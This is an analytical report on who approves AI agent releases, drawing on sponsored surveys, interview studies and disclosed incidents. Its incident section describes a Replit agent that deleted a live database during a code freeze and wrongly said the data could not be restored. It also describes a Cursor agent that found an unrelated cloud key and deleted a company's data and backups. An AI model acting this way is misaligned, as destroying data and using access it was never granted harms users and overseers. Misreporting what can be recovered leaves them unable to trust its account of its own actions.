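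Sponsors, like the people who retell their surveys, can misstate what a percentage counts. According to TechInformed, EMA asked respondents what had happened to *most* of their agent pilots that did not reach production. Of those who answered, 19% said they had paused them indefinitely and 12% said they had discontinued or abandoned them. In its press release, Cequence Security adds these figures and reports that 31% of agent pilots were paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned. But the 31% is a share of respondents, and it counts a respondent with one failed pilot the same as a respondent with thirty. The question also left out pilots that succeeded, so the share of all pilots that were paused or abandoned could be much lower.

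### Whether speed wins

In November, *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on the largest survey about the pace of approval. The research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The sponsor was apparently Avanade, a technology consultancy whose chief executive comments on the results. In the survey, 87% of respondents said AI initiatives need faster authorisation if their company is to stay competitive. Among those 87%, 91% also said the company's approach to approving, monitoring and controlling AI needs to be more effective.

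Multiplying the two shows that 79% of all respondents want approval to be both faster and more effective. These goals can be compatible, since a reviewer who reran the tests within a day would be both faster and stricter than a monthly committee that reads the sponsor's summary. But most managers probably had no particular design in mind, and their answers don't show which goal they would give up if a company couldn't have both.

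Of the respondents who called for faster authorisation, 91% also wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. The figure for the whole sample was 87%, which implies that only about 60% of the other respondents wanted better controls. People stuck with a bad process may want everything about it to improve. Some of the overlap may also come from the way people answer surveys, since some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out and would therefore agree with both.

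Questions about priorities are less prone to this problem, because it is harder to agree with everything. Pogorelec reports that 45% of respondents put strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their company's highest priorities, and only 26% named deploying AI as quickly as possible. But managers can say this without giving anything up, and their answers don't show whether they would let governance postpone a launch they had already announced.

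Security executives gave a different impression in Okta's survey, where 48% said their organisation puts innovation ahead of security. The figure rose to 61% among organisations with the least developed controls. The executives were describing priorities that their colleagues largely set, and had no reason to present them favourably. However, a security chief who wants a larger budget has a reason to say that the company neglects security.

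Zapier, which sells software for automating office work, asked executives about their company's main approach to deployment. Of those surveyed, 41% said their company puts AI workflows into production quickly, even if it has to refine the controls along the way, while 47% said it waits until governance and testing are "fully locked in".

The 47% looks high compared with other evidence. In the survey that Zorz reported, 62% of IT and security decision-makers agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. If the two samples were alike, at least 9% of companies would have to belong to both groups, because the percentages add up to 109%. The samples differ, so this is only an illustration, but a company could belong to both groups if it normally waits for testing to finish and makes an exception when a senior manager insists. Each such exception is an override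 in practice, but an executive could accurately describe the company's "main approach" without mentioning it.

Zapier has published other surveys with numbers that are easy to confuse with these. The 88% in Steele (2026), *88% of enterprises now use or test AI agents*, comes from its survey of agent use and is unrelated to Gravitee's 88% for incidents. In Zapier's survey of AI pilots, problems with infrastructure, data quality and integration blocked 41% of stalled pilots, the same figure as for companies that move fast. Legal, compliance and privacy concerns blocked 29%, which suggests that lawyers and privacy officers do stop some projects, though less often than technical problems do. A stalled pilot also differs from a blocked release, because its sponsor may have lost interest during legal review.

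None of these surveys measures the harm caused by deploying AI quickly. Pogorelec reports that, of the companies that had deployed or scaled AI at speed, 46% had run into security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems and 25% had lost some visibility or control. Without the same figures for slower companies, we cannot tell how many of these problems haste caused. Large companies with many AI systems would have more problems at any speed.

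### What the sponsors did not ask

Two surveys came close to asking whether reviews block releases. SecureWorld reports that 67.8% of respondents to EMA's survey had seen a security or governance review directly "delay or stop" an agent's deployment. In Zapier's *The Ultimate Enterprise AI Governance Report*, 93% of leaders said that governance constraints at least occasionally keep AI initiatives from reaching production. So reviews affect releases at many companies, which the public accounts of company release gates don't show.

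EMA put delays and refusals in the same answer, so a company whose reviewer once delayed an agent for two days counts the same as one whose committee has refused ten agents. The roughly 65 respondents who had seen neither don't necessarily work at companies with lax release checks, because of the self-censorship that Aghion and Tirole describe. Zapier's wording is even broader, since a team that gives up halfway through a long form has also met a governance constraint.

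In other surveys, "blocking" usually means stopping a single action by a running agent, not stopping its launch. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, asked what companies do when an agent exceeds its scope and found that 38% require a person to approve the action, 24% require a log entry, and 11% block the action automatically. The checkpoints in Singapore's framework also control single actions.

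No survey discussed here reports how often companies released an agent over a reviewer's objection, who made that decision, whether anyone recorded it, or whether the reviewer could appeal to someone more senior. This matters because a block means little if the sponsor can usually get it lifted. In EMA's survey, 67.8% of respondents had seen a delay or a stop, but some of those stops may have been lifted after the sponsor appealed to the CIO.

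The sponsors' interests explain part of this. Cequence sells protection against agents that exceed their permissions, and many of the questions EMA asked on its behalf concern permissions, inventories and monitoring. The survey's main findings support the case for buying Cequence's products. A sponsor can get such findings without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions and the headline. It can also present a favourable result as bad news. According to SecureWorld, the report treats the 67.8% as a sign that governance arrives late and causes friction, but the figure could equally mean that reviewers at two thirds of the companies have some real authority.

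Sponsors sometimes help to write the questions too. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, paid for a different Cloud Security Alliance survey and developed the questionnaire with the Alliance's analysts, who then analyzed the responses themselves. The Alliance disclosed this arrangement. The survey received 445 responses from IT and security professionals in September and November 2025. Deloitte advises companies on governance and BCG advises them on AI strategy, so both consultancies also benefit if clients conclude that they need help in those areas.

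The other weakness is self-reporting bias, which a larger sample does not reduce. Ivanti warns that people may be biased when they judge their own efforts or their organisation's capabilities. Pogorelec likewise notes that the 3,600 managers reported what they believe their teams are running. In Zapier's governance survey, executives at the largest companies reported less rule-breaking by staff, and Zapier suspects that they are too far from the work to see it.

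Answers also depend on the respondent's rank. According to Zapier, practitioners are three times as likely as leaders to say that governance almost always blocks projects. Leaders may underestimate the obstacles because their own projects get through, or practitioners may blame reviewers for projects that failed for other reasons. If a survey did ask about overrides, the CIO answering could be the one who ordered them.

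Self-ratings can also produce misleading correlations. Ivanti found comprehensive governance at 69% of organisations where AI was at business-critical scale, compared with 15% of those still experimenting, and concludes that governance improves with maturity. But IT professionals supplied both ratings, and someone proud of their company's AI will tend to rate it highly on both. Okta reports that none of the companies in its "advanced" group struggled to identify and stop a rogue agent. It defined that group as companies with automated, real-time access controls and continuous monitoring, so the result follows partly from the definition.

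A better survey would ask about events. Respondents would take the last agent that their company released and answer four questions:

- Who, by name of post, could have stopped the release?
- Did anyone object in writing before it went live?
- If so, did the company resolve the objection first, or release the agent anyway?
- Who signed the decision, and whose budget gained from it?

People remember a recent case more accurately than they estimate an average, and questions about a specific case leave less room for flattering phrases such as "risk review processes". A sample of 200 companies would be large enough to show whether overrides are rare or routine, if respondents could answer anonymously. The researchers should question the product manager and the reviewer separately. If they disagreed about who could have stopped the release, that would show that the company's written policy had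 not settled the matter for the people it covers.

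## What reviewers, product managers and engineers say in interviews

The main evidence on how rank and the pressure to ship affect release decisions comes from academic studies based on long, confidential interviews with the people involved. Researchers asked them what happens when someone objects to a launch, a question that industry surveys rarely included. Because interviewees describe what they remember and believe, the studies are better evidence of how a decision can go wrong than of how often it does.

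Most of these researchers use the idea of decoupling, from the sociology of organisations. Decoupling happens when an organisation adopts a formal structure because outsiders expect one, then keeps it separate from daily work. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) give the example of a school principal who introduces a scheme to improve teaching but rarely visits classrooms to see whether teachers follow it.

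Staff may not follow a release policy, or they may follow it without getting the intended results. Suppose the retailer's policy requires a reviewer to approve every new version of its refund agent. If the product team releases versions without asking, an auditor can find this by comparing the release log with the approvals. If the reviewer approves every version after reading a summary, and the agent keeps paying wrongful refunds at the same rate, staff are following the policy but it isn't working. An auditor can find that only by looking at evidence about the refunds.

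Ali and colleagues expected AI ethics to be prone to the gap between practice and results. Earlier research had linked that gap to goals that are hard to measure and to public demands for transparency, which make openly breaking a policy look like a moral failure. A company under such pressure may hold every review its policy promises without the reviews changing much.

### Reviewers who could not stop a launch

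For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. All worked on "responsible AI", the industry's name for efforts to make AI systems fair, safe and accountable. Such jobs were new, and 11 of the 26 did the work voluntarily, on top of their official duties. Interviewees said their organisations most often acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press. Several said colleagues listened to their concerns because of their own seniority. A less senior data scientist who had seen ethical problems said that "more senior people are making the decisions".

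When the researchers asked about an ideal future, most interviewees imagined mandatory reviews before a team released a new feature. A few organisations already had review processes or internal review boards, but such requirements were still mostly an aspiration in 2019.

The same paper also reports calls for a veto, which came from workshop participants rather than the interviewees. The researchers presented early results at a workshop during a machine learning conference, where 13 groups of four to six people discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to oversight committees, board members and outside investors, to be able to stop a system, with no other consideration overriding their decision. People who choose to attend such a workshop are likely to favour strong reviewers. The veto would also be hard to set up, because a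 chief executive can normally take back any power a subordinate holds, and the company would need a way to correct a mistaken veto.

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former reviewers of this kind at technology and consulting firms with about 6,000 employees or more. They also spent about 40 hours observing public talks, conferences and webinars, but did not observe work inside companies. They contacted more than 150 professionals, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. This may have biased the results toward complaints, if people with a grievance were more willing to talk, or away from them, if those with the worst stories had signed the strictest agreements.

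The reviewers found product teams friendly but often could not get them to act. Product managers controlled the time and resources a review needed, such as staff hours for a fairness test or money to replace a faulty dataset. They resisted most when a recommendation threatened to delay a launch. The interviewees said senior leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations, so a product manager who refused to give a reviewer two weeks may have been enforcing a deadline set by those leaders.

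Teams also often consulted reviewers late, after training a model and shortly before its planned release, when even a sensible change could mean missing the date. Reviewers who joined at the design stage reported better experiences. An early review would usually disrupt a team's work less, but a product manager who expects it to cause trouble has a reason to put it off.

Reviewers needed senior support to delay a launch, and a former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would give it. Reviewers could also be too junior for the decisions left to them. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his company left because he expected to be the one who had to tell a team to cancel its launch. He said this put pressure on people "who are often not senior enough to be making those decisions".

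Without formal authority, reviewers relied on personal relationships, which reorganisations kept breaking. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not learn enough about past work to avoid repeating projects colleagues had already tried. A reviewer at a deploying company whose influence depends on a good relationship with the head of customer service would lose that influence when that person changed jobs, but would keep a written power to block releases.

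The same intern worked at a company that made money by keeping users engaged. His task was to find evidence that harm from the product would cost the company more than slowing the product down. The evidence had to be nearly conclusive, and he never saw anyone produce it. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe a special case in which one project is harmful and the evidence can be verified. A superior who knows nothing about the projects can then refuse every proposal until her subordinate shows that his is not the harmful one. This company had the opposite default and carried on as before unless someone produced the evidence against the product.

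Nobody seemed to have set a pass mark either. When reviewers introduced engineers to tools that measure how fairly a model treats different groups, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%. The reviewers often had no answer. A company that can't answer this reasonable question has given no one the first of the four powers over a release, which is setting the tests and thresholds.

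A minority of interviewees described a more formal process, which they mostly liked. Every team assessed its product's impact at the start, and a committee had to approve any "sensitive use". The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of an AI ethics team at their company. Six acquaintances are too few to generalise from, but reviewers at some companies may have little authority because product managers don't know they exist.

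### What engineers can do with an objection

Engineers often see a problem first, because they build the system and run the tests. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues collected 115 survey responses from software engineers in 2022 and interviewed 21 of them about ethical concerns with any software, not only AI. They looked for people who had such concerns, so their results can't show how common the concerns are. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) gives a rough idea. It reports a survey of 421 developers, over half of whom had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company.

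The engineers could usually propose a fix but needed a manager to approve the time for it. One engineer had to add location tracking to an app that most employees had installed on their own phones. He suggested switching the tracking off whenever employees left the work site. His manager shared his privacy concern but called the fix too much work and refused to approve it. Another engineer worked on software that rounded map coordinates and so could wrongly deny people insurance. He proposed flagging borderline properties for a further check. The client said she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him.

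A few engineers stopped work that they had no formal right to stop. One thought that a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients, and told his manager to discipline or fire him because he was not going to do it. Management then reconsidered whether it needed the update. His refusal had the effect of a block, but it depended on his willingness to lose his job. Others lacked that freedom because they had families to support or feared a bad reference. One interviewee explained that Indian engineers on American work visas often have to find a new job quickly after losing one or leave the country.

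Resigning or refusing work had mixed results. One engineer heard that his client cancelled the project after he left, while another turned down a contract and saw the company hire someone else. Some stayed and resisted in secret. One engineer, whose employer wanted a way around spam filters, deliberately built a poor workaround. Secret resistance is a bad substitute for a release gate, because it leaves no record and a reviewer who finds the fault cannot tell it from an ordinary mistake.

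Managers' reactions to an objection depended partly on how much it threatened the business. When an engineer reported that a safety simulation for construction cranes seemed wrong, the company investigated at once and found a data-entry error. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in raising his concern, because it was about the loans themselves. At the retailer, an engineer who reports nine wrongful refunds would probably get a hearing, but one who argues that software should not decide refunds at all is asking the sponsor to give up the project.

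Some engineers also found it harder to object to a boss they liked. One said working remotely helped because he felt less attached to his manager and cared less about the manager's opinion. A reviewer embedded in a product team would face the same difficulty, even if nobody pressured them.

### Named approvers and a fixed launch date

By 2023 some technology companies had built the compulsory reviews that Rakova's interviewees had hoped for. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies, held between February and July 2023. The more advanced companies had several checkpoints before release, with named people responsible for approving each stage. Some reviews had begun as optional, with reviewers chasing product teams to take part, and became compulsory once senior leaders supported them.

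At these gates, product teams had to submit risk assessments and test results. Senior leaders read them closely enough to question whether a team had picked flattering data. Reviewers could insist on essential changes before a release and leave less urgent ones until later.

Ahlawat and colleagues conclude that, in a dispute, "product makes the final call". A scientist whose team had to reduce the risks of a major new product was told, "You have 3 months before we ship", and was also told that the team's findings would make no difference. The company had well-defined guidelines and release procedures. This is one person's account, but it shows that a company can have a formal release check that cannot delay a launch.

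The same scientist described a dispute over a generative AI product. The reviewers wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it considered the feature an important selling point. The reviewers could not block the feature, which was the part that worried them most, but the product team accepted their stricter limits elsewhere in the system.

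Reviewers had more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because measuring has little effect on the product team, while a fix may delay the launch. Product teams could also make measuring difficult by withholding information on which reviewers' real authority depends. One team did not give reviewers access to a version that matched what customers would use, so the reviewers had to write their own programs to collect the product's outputs. Another interviewee said that product teams sometimes kept release dates secret.

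Not every reviewer wanted to make the final decision. The scientist with the three-month deadline was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide, because a product also has to benefit its users and be affordable to run. This is a serious argument, since someone has to weigh the risks against the benefits and a reviewer mostly sees the risks. It is weaker when another department bears the losses, as in the refund example.

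Product teams did give way over legal requirements. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer called a change legally required, that would override any amount of disagreement from executives. The lawyer in this account prevails without outranking anyone, because the company fears an outside penalty. Few laws yet penalize a company for how it releases an agent, so reviewers at most deploying companies will have less legal backing. During a public scandal, reviewers could also impose changes that product teams would normally have resisted.

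Reviewers adapted by choosing concerns that they could present as legal risks or product defects. One product manager who worked on fairness said that a fix had almost no chance if it addressed no legal risk and would seriously hurt the product. A record of accepted recommendations can make reviewers look more powerful than they are, because they have already dropped those they expected to be rejected. Their jobs were also insecure, and several interviewees were laid off before or after the interviews.

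### The product managers' own account

In most of these accounts, reviewers and engineers describe product managers. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) asked product managers themselves, interviewing 25 in the United States, four fifths of them in the technology industry. They also surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs in several countries. Only about a fifth of the survey respondents worked in information technology. Others worked in manufacturing, retail, finance and health care, so the survey covers more of the industries where deploying companies operate than the earlier studies did. But just under half of the respondents were product managers, and almost a quarter worked in product marketing.

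The product managers said that they uphold standards set by higher management and that the important ethical decisions are made above them. Smith and colleagues call this role a "guardrail". Earlier researchers had described a larger role, in which product managers are gatekeepers who decide whether an ethical concern holds up a product.

Some interviewees assumed that another team had already checked the product. One said that a product passes through so many teams and so much bureaucracy before launch that "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". This assumption was more common at larger companies with specialised departments. Adding another review department could therefore weaken release checks if it gives other teams another reason to assume the product has been approved.

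Another interviewee said that promotions and rewards were "very tied to shipping stuff", which gives product managers a personal reason to dislike delay. The same person complained about companies that stop people from shipping without telling them how to proceed, and called the result a disaster. Kovrr advises reviewers to name the missing evidence when they block an agent, which leaves the product manager a way to ship it and be rewarded.

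The most common complaint in the survey was uncertainty about what responsible use looks like, which 77% said had been a challenge for them or their team. One interviewee said that many people don't know what to test or why they need to test. Fewer respondents, 37%, cited a lack of incentives. Some weak agents may therefore be released because nobody has told the product team what to look for, without anyone deciding to take a risk.

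Only 14.2% of respondents reported adversarial testing, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and 25.4% reported auditing generative AI tools. Nearly half (46.9%) took steps to protect data privacy, and about 20% reported no action. The researchers asked what people do "when using gen AI tools", and some respondents may only use a chatbot to write emails or marketing copy. At other companies, a security team may do this testing. The share of products tested this way before launch could therefore be much higher than 14.2%, which is the share of people in product jobs who reported doing it.

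Smith and colleagues distinguish steps that a product manager can take alone, such as asking about a model's limitations, from steps that need money, specialists and approval from above, such as audits, adversarial testing and delaying a product. Their questionnaire did not list delaying or stopping a release as an option, so the results don't show how many product managers had ever done either.

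The study has other limits. Interviewees reported on their own behaviour, and those already interested in responsible AI may have been more willing to volunteer. Google funded the research, and a large technology company circulated the call for participants, although the researchers promised that the company would not see the data.

### Why an odds ratio of 14 does not mean "14 times more likely"

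Smith and colleagues also tested whether these practices were more common in organisations with written principles, a policy on generative AI, clear incentives, or leaders who had expressed commitment to responsible AI. For each of eight practices, they ran a logistic regression, which relates a yes-or-no outcome to several conditions at once, and adjusted for company size and industry.

Leadership commitment, principles and policies were each associated with greater use of all eight practices. Clear incentives were associated with greater use of all but two, protecting data privacy and documenting data and models, which a product manager can do without much help. This fits the researchers' view that incentives matter most for work that needs other people's time.

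The largest result linked a generative AI policy to adversarial testing, with an odds ratio of 14.44. The paper describes this as making the practice up to fourteen times "more likely", and a reader will naturally take that to mean fourteen times the probability. But an odds ratio compares odds. If the probability of something is *p*, its odds are

*p* / (1 − *p*).

If 5% of people at organisations without a policy do adversarial testing, their odds of doing it are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of 0.76 for people at organisations with a policy. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so 0.76/1.76, or about 43%. That is 8.6 times the original 5%, which is a large difference but far less than fourteen times, which would be 70%.

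The 5% is an assumption, and the multiple depends on it:

| Share testing without a policy (assumed) | Share testing with a policy, at an odds ratio of 14.44 | How many times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 12.7 |
| 2% | 23% | 11.4 |
| 5% | 43% | 8.6 |
| 10% | 62% | 6.2 |

The overall figure of 14.2% can be used to judge roughly which row is realistic. Ignoring the other conditions, it would fit the 5% row if about a quarter of respondents had a policy at work, and the 2% row if about six in ten did. The estimate is imprecise because 14.2% of 303 is only 43 people.

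The association also does not prove that policies cause testing, so a company that only writes a policy should not expect its testing to increase eightfold. A bank that expects questions from its regulator may write a policy and hire people to attack its systems for the same reason. Smith and colleagues suggest that both may belong to one strategy. The same person reported on both the policy and the testing, and someone who takes part in adversarial testing is more likely than a colleague in marketing to know that a policy exists.

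### Who holds the decision

The studies give different answers depending on whom the researchers asked.

| Study | Who spoke | Who decides, by their account |
|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | People working on responsible AI | More senior staff |
| Ali and colleagues | Mostly reviewers | Product managers, within launch dates set by leaders |
| Widder and colleagues | Software engineers | Managers and clients |
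| Ahlawat and colleagues | Reviewers | Product teams, unless the law requires otherwise |
| Smith and colleagues | Product managers | Higher management |

When interviewers asked who is responsible for preventing harm, hardly anyone named their own group. Chief executives and security chiefs did name their own in industry surveys, but there they were asked who runs AI, a role that is flattering to claim.

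Smith and colleagues suggest one way to reconcile the two accounts of the product manager. Engineers may believe that product managers decide, while product managers believe that their superiors do, and it may be that nobody decides. Both accounts would then be sincere, and each group would be wrong only about what the others were doing. At the retailer, for example, an engineer might see nine wrongful refunds and assume that the product manager will weigh them. The product manager might assume that the compliance department has approved the agent, when compliance has only recorded a concern and expects the product manager to act on it. The vice-president might see a launch date and no formal objection. The agent would then go live on that date, although nobody had decided that nine failures were acceptable.

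The two accounts may also concern different decisions. The product manager controls this week's work, while her superiors control the launch date and the rules for promotion. When a reviewer asks for two more weeks and she refuses, the reviewer concludes that she controls the release, but she thinks she is passing on a deadline. In that case, an executive did make the decision by setting the date, perhaps months before anyone had test results.

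Product managers may have more power than they admit. They were talking to researchers about responsibility, and it is more comfortable to say that someone else makes the decision. Reviewers have a similar reason to say that they had no power over a product that later caused harm.

Researchers could separate these explanations by choosing one launch and interviewing the engineer, the reviewer, the product manager and her boss about it. If each named someone else as the decision-maker, the decision probably had no owner. Researchers could also ask whether the product manager had ever postponed a launch for commercial reasons, such as an unfinished advertising campaign. If she could do that, she could also have postponed this launch for a failed safety test. In the existing studies, researchers mostly interviewed people in one role at a time, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

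Without waiting for the research, a company can name one person for each release and keep the agent offline until that person signs off. If everyone then assumes that someone else has dealt with the problem, the release is delayed, and the sponsor will notice and complain. Without this rule, the same assumption could lead to an unsafe release, which might go unnoticed for months.

### Companies that buy their models, and agents

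Most of these interviews took place at large technology companies, many of which build their own AI and employ specialists to review it. A typical deploying company does neither. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to covering such companies, with interviews of 19 people between February and May 2025. Most of them built products on models accessed through a vendor, in fields such as health care, law and city services. Twelve worked at organisations with no more than about 500 people.

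Their checks were much less formal than the gates Ahlawat and colleagues described. Twelve interviewees began with "vibe checks", trying the product and judging by feel whether its answers were good. The researchers defend this as a sensible way to start with unpredictable software, and some teams turned their impressions into written criteria. But ten interviewees had to campaign inside their organisations to have evaluation taken seriously. Some teams were still working out what to test, so "decoupling" may not describe them, because it requires a policy that practice can depart from.

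Even good tests did not always lead to repairs, because interviewees often couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the documents the system had looked up or the vendor's model. This weakens the case for blocking a release. If no one can say what another month of work would achieve, the sponsor can fairly argue for releasing the product now with some limits.

The results also lost detail before reaching the people who would use them. One data scientist reported only the F1 score, a single measure of accuracy, because colleagues could follow one number even if they did not know what it measured. F1 combines two kinds of error, false alarms and missed cases, and a manager might care far more about one than the other. A manager who approves a release based on F1 therefore depends on the judgment of whoever chose that score.

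Interview studies of AI agents appeared in 2026, but most concern people who use agents, not those who approve their release. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) draws on 18 interviews and 115 survey responses about how software practitioners respond to permission requests from agents on their own computers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports developers' accounts of how they choose and supervise agents that write code. Letting an agent run one command is a separate decision from judging that agent safe for customers.

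*Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that practitioners feared agents that keep giving themselves new tasks with no clear human owner to switch them off, especially agents that can change records irreversibly. One insisted that a person must validate any change an agent makes to machinery settings. Both points concern agents that are already running, but the missing owner is a problem at release too, because an agent with no owner in use probably had nobody accountable for launching it.

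*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) comes closest to describing an agent's release gate. It includes four practitioners who worked at or with one e-commerce platform. One, a compliance lead, handles safety testing before release and agent evaluation, and follows up findings through tickets and quarterly reports. Another is responsible for the rules for adversarial testing and reports to the company's leaders. So at least one e-commerce company has staff outside engineering who test agents before launch. This doesn't show that they can stop a launch, since a ticket can stay open while the agent goes live, and a quarterly report may arrive weeks later.

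The older findings probably apply to agents in part. Launch dates, promotions and late reviews would put the same pressure on a product manager releasing an agent as on one releasing a photo filter. But many of the reviewers in those studies worked on fairness, and struggled because they could not quantify the harm. Some of an agent's mistakes can be measured in money. A reviewer who can show that wrongful refunds will cost store operations $14,400 a month has the kind of evidence that the intern at the engagement company could never find, and has an ally in the manager who would have to pay.

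## What disclosed AI agent incidents reveal about who approved the release

The people in these interview studies spoke in confidence, so outsiders cannot match their stories to a product. When an AI system fails in public, outsiders have a named company, a date and sometimes a document. To judge the release check, they also need to know what went live, what check it had passed, who approved it, whether anyone objected, and what changed afterwards. In the six cases below, companies and reporters usually explain what went live and what changed, but give much less detail about checks and objections. None of the company statements quoted here names the person or position that approved the release.

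### Air Canada was liable whoever approved its chatbot

Air Canada's chatbot only produced text, so it was not an AI agent, but its failure led to a full written ruling. In November 2022 it told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and could not get back the difference between that price and the bereavement fare.

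In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, ordered the airline to pay $812.02. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

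The decision does not cover who had approved the chatbot, what tests it had passed or whether anyone had objected, and Rivers did not need to know any of this to decide the case. He noted that Air Canada provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. A customer in Moffatt's position can therefore win without finding the manager responsible, and the company cannot avoid liability by blaming a junior employee or the software.

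The standard of reasonable care gives companies a reason to document their release checks. Test results and a signed approval might have helped Air Canada show that it had taken reasonable care. But these records could also include an objection that a manager had overruled, which would help the customer. A company that expects only small claims may decide it is safer to keep no records.

In February 2023, almost three months after Moffatt first applied for the refund, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. An update is also a release, but the decision does not show who would have had to approve it.

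### Builders who review their own work

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app when it deleted a live database of executives' contact details, despite a "code freeze", a period when nothing is supposed to change. According to an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish university blog post, Lemkin had built the app entirely on Replit and had worked with the agent for nine days.

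Lemkin controlled the release gate for his app, and Replit controlled the one for the agent. Lemkin was his app's sponsor, engineer and reviewer, so nobody else was in a position to object. Replit had released the agent in a form that could alter a customer's live data while it worked on an unfinished version of the app. Lemkin could tell the agent to stop making changes, but that instruction did not remove its access to the live data.

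Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". Fortune (2025) reports that he announced automatic separation of development databases from live ones, better ways to restore earlier versions, and a planning-only mode in which the agent cannot change the code. These limits are sensible, but they do not show how Replit came to approve an agent without them. According to NDTV, Masad also promised a post-mortem to "determine exactly what happened", which would be the natural place to explain that approval.

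The agent had also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he then restored it. Reviewers investigating a failure should therefore check the logs and backups before relying on the agent's explanation.

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS and the backups stored with it. PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. The agent searched a file that had nothing to do with its task, came across a key to PocketOS's cloud account, and deleted a storage volume with it.

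Crane blamed the vendors and said his setup was "exactly what these vendors tell developers to do". Critics replied that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age.

Crane's answer points to a weakness that many release checks probably share. A reviewer who looks only at the permissions that someone meant to grant would approve an agent like this one, even though it also has the permissions of every key in every file it can read. The reviewer could search those files for keys before release, or plant a harmless fake key in the test environment and see whether the agent uses it.

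People argued publicly about vendors and access much more than about who at PocketOS had decided that the agent was safe to use. In a company that small, the founder or an engineer who reported to him probably made that decision, so there was probably no independent reviewer.

The main reported fix came from Railway, the cloud provider. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway restored the data and began to delay deletions made through the route the agent had used, as it already did for deletions that customers made through its control panel. Crane also called for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete on its own, such as a text message or an email to a person, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Only the vendor can release such a safeguard, though a deploying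 company can ask for it.

### An objection from call-centre staff

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after it deployed a voice bot to sort incoming calls. The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. Staff disagreed, and the Finance Sector Union reported in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* that call volumes were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones.

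Even if the bank's figure was right, it looks too small to justify the cuts. Two thousand calls a week is about 44 for each of the 45 jobs, or nine a day. Each call would have had to take about 50 minutes to fill a 38-hour week. The bank may have had other grounds, such as shorter calls or an expected further fall, but a reviewer could have questioned the cuts using only the sponsor's own figure.

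The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank conceded that workloads had increased, and its chief executive, Matt Comyn, said it had apologised to staff, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). The bank let the affected staff either stay or take a payment and leave.

Crozier (2025), in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, quotes the bank's explanation that its initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". In that explanation, the bank attributes the error to the assessment but does not say who made or accepted it. The bank confirmed to Information Age that its decision about the jobs had been wrong.

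The case shows that people who work beside an AI system can have evidence that its sponsor lacks or ignores. The staff could see the queue of callers, while the bank relied on an estimate of calls avoided. Their union could also take the bank before an outside tribunal. A reviewer inside a company rarely has that option, though Ahlawat's interviewees described something similar when a lawyer could cite a legal requirement. The case does not show how the bank approved the bot, because the staff objected to the job cuts after the bot was live.

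### Binance's own AI tool in an attacker's hands

In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that the hackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools. On October 20 the AI tool helped them reach two more engineers' computers, according to Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*.

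Segal considers the use of the victim's own AI tool the only new element and says the other steps did not require a model. One of them was an "over-broad deployment permission", which presumably means an account could release software more widely than its owner's job required. If so, the attackers benefited from a badly designed release gate as well as the AI tool. Segal's company sells a system that detects suspicious activity in video calls, but this part of his analysis does little to promote it.

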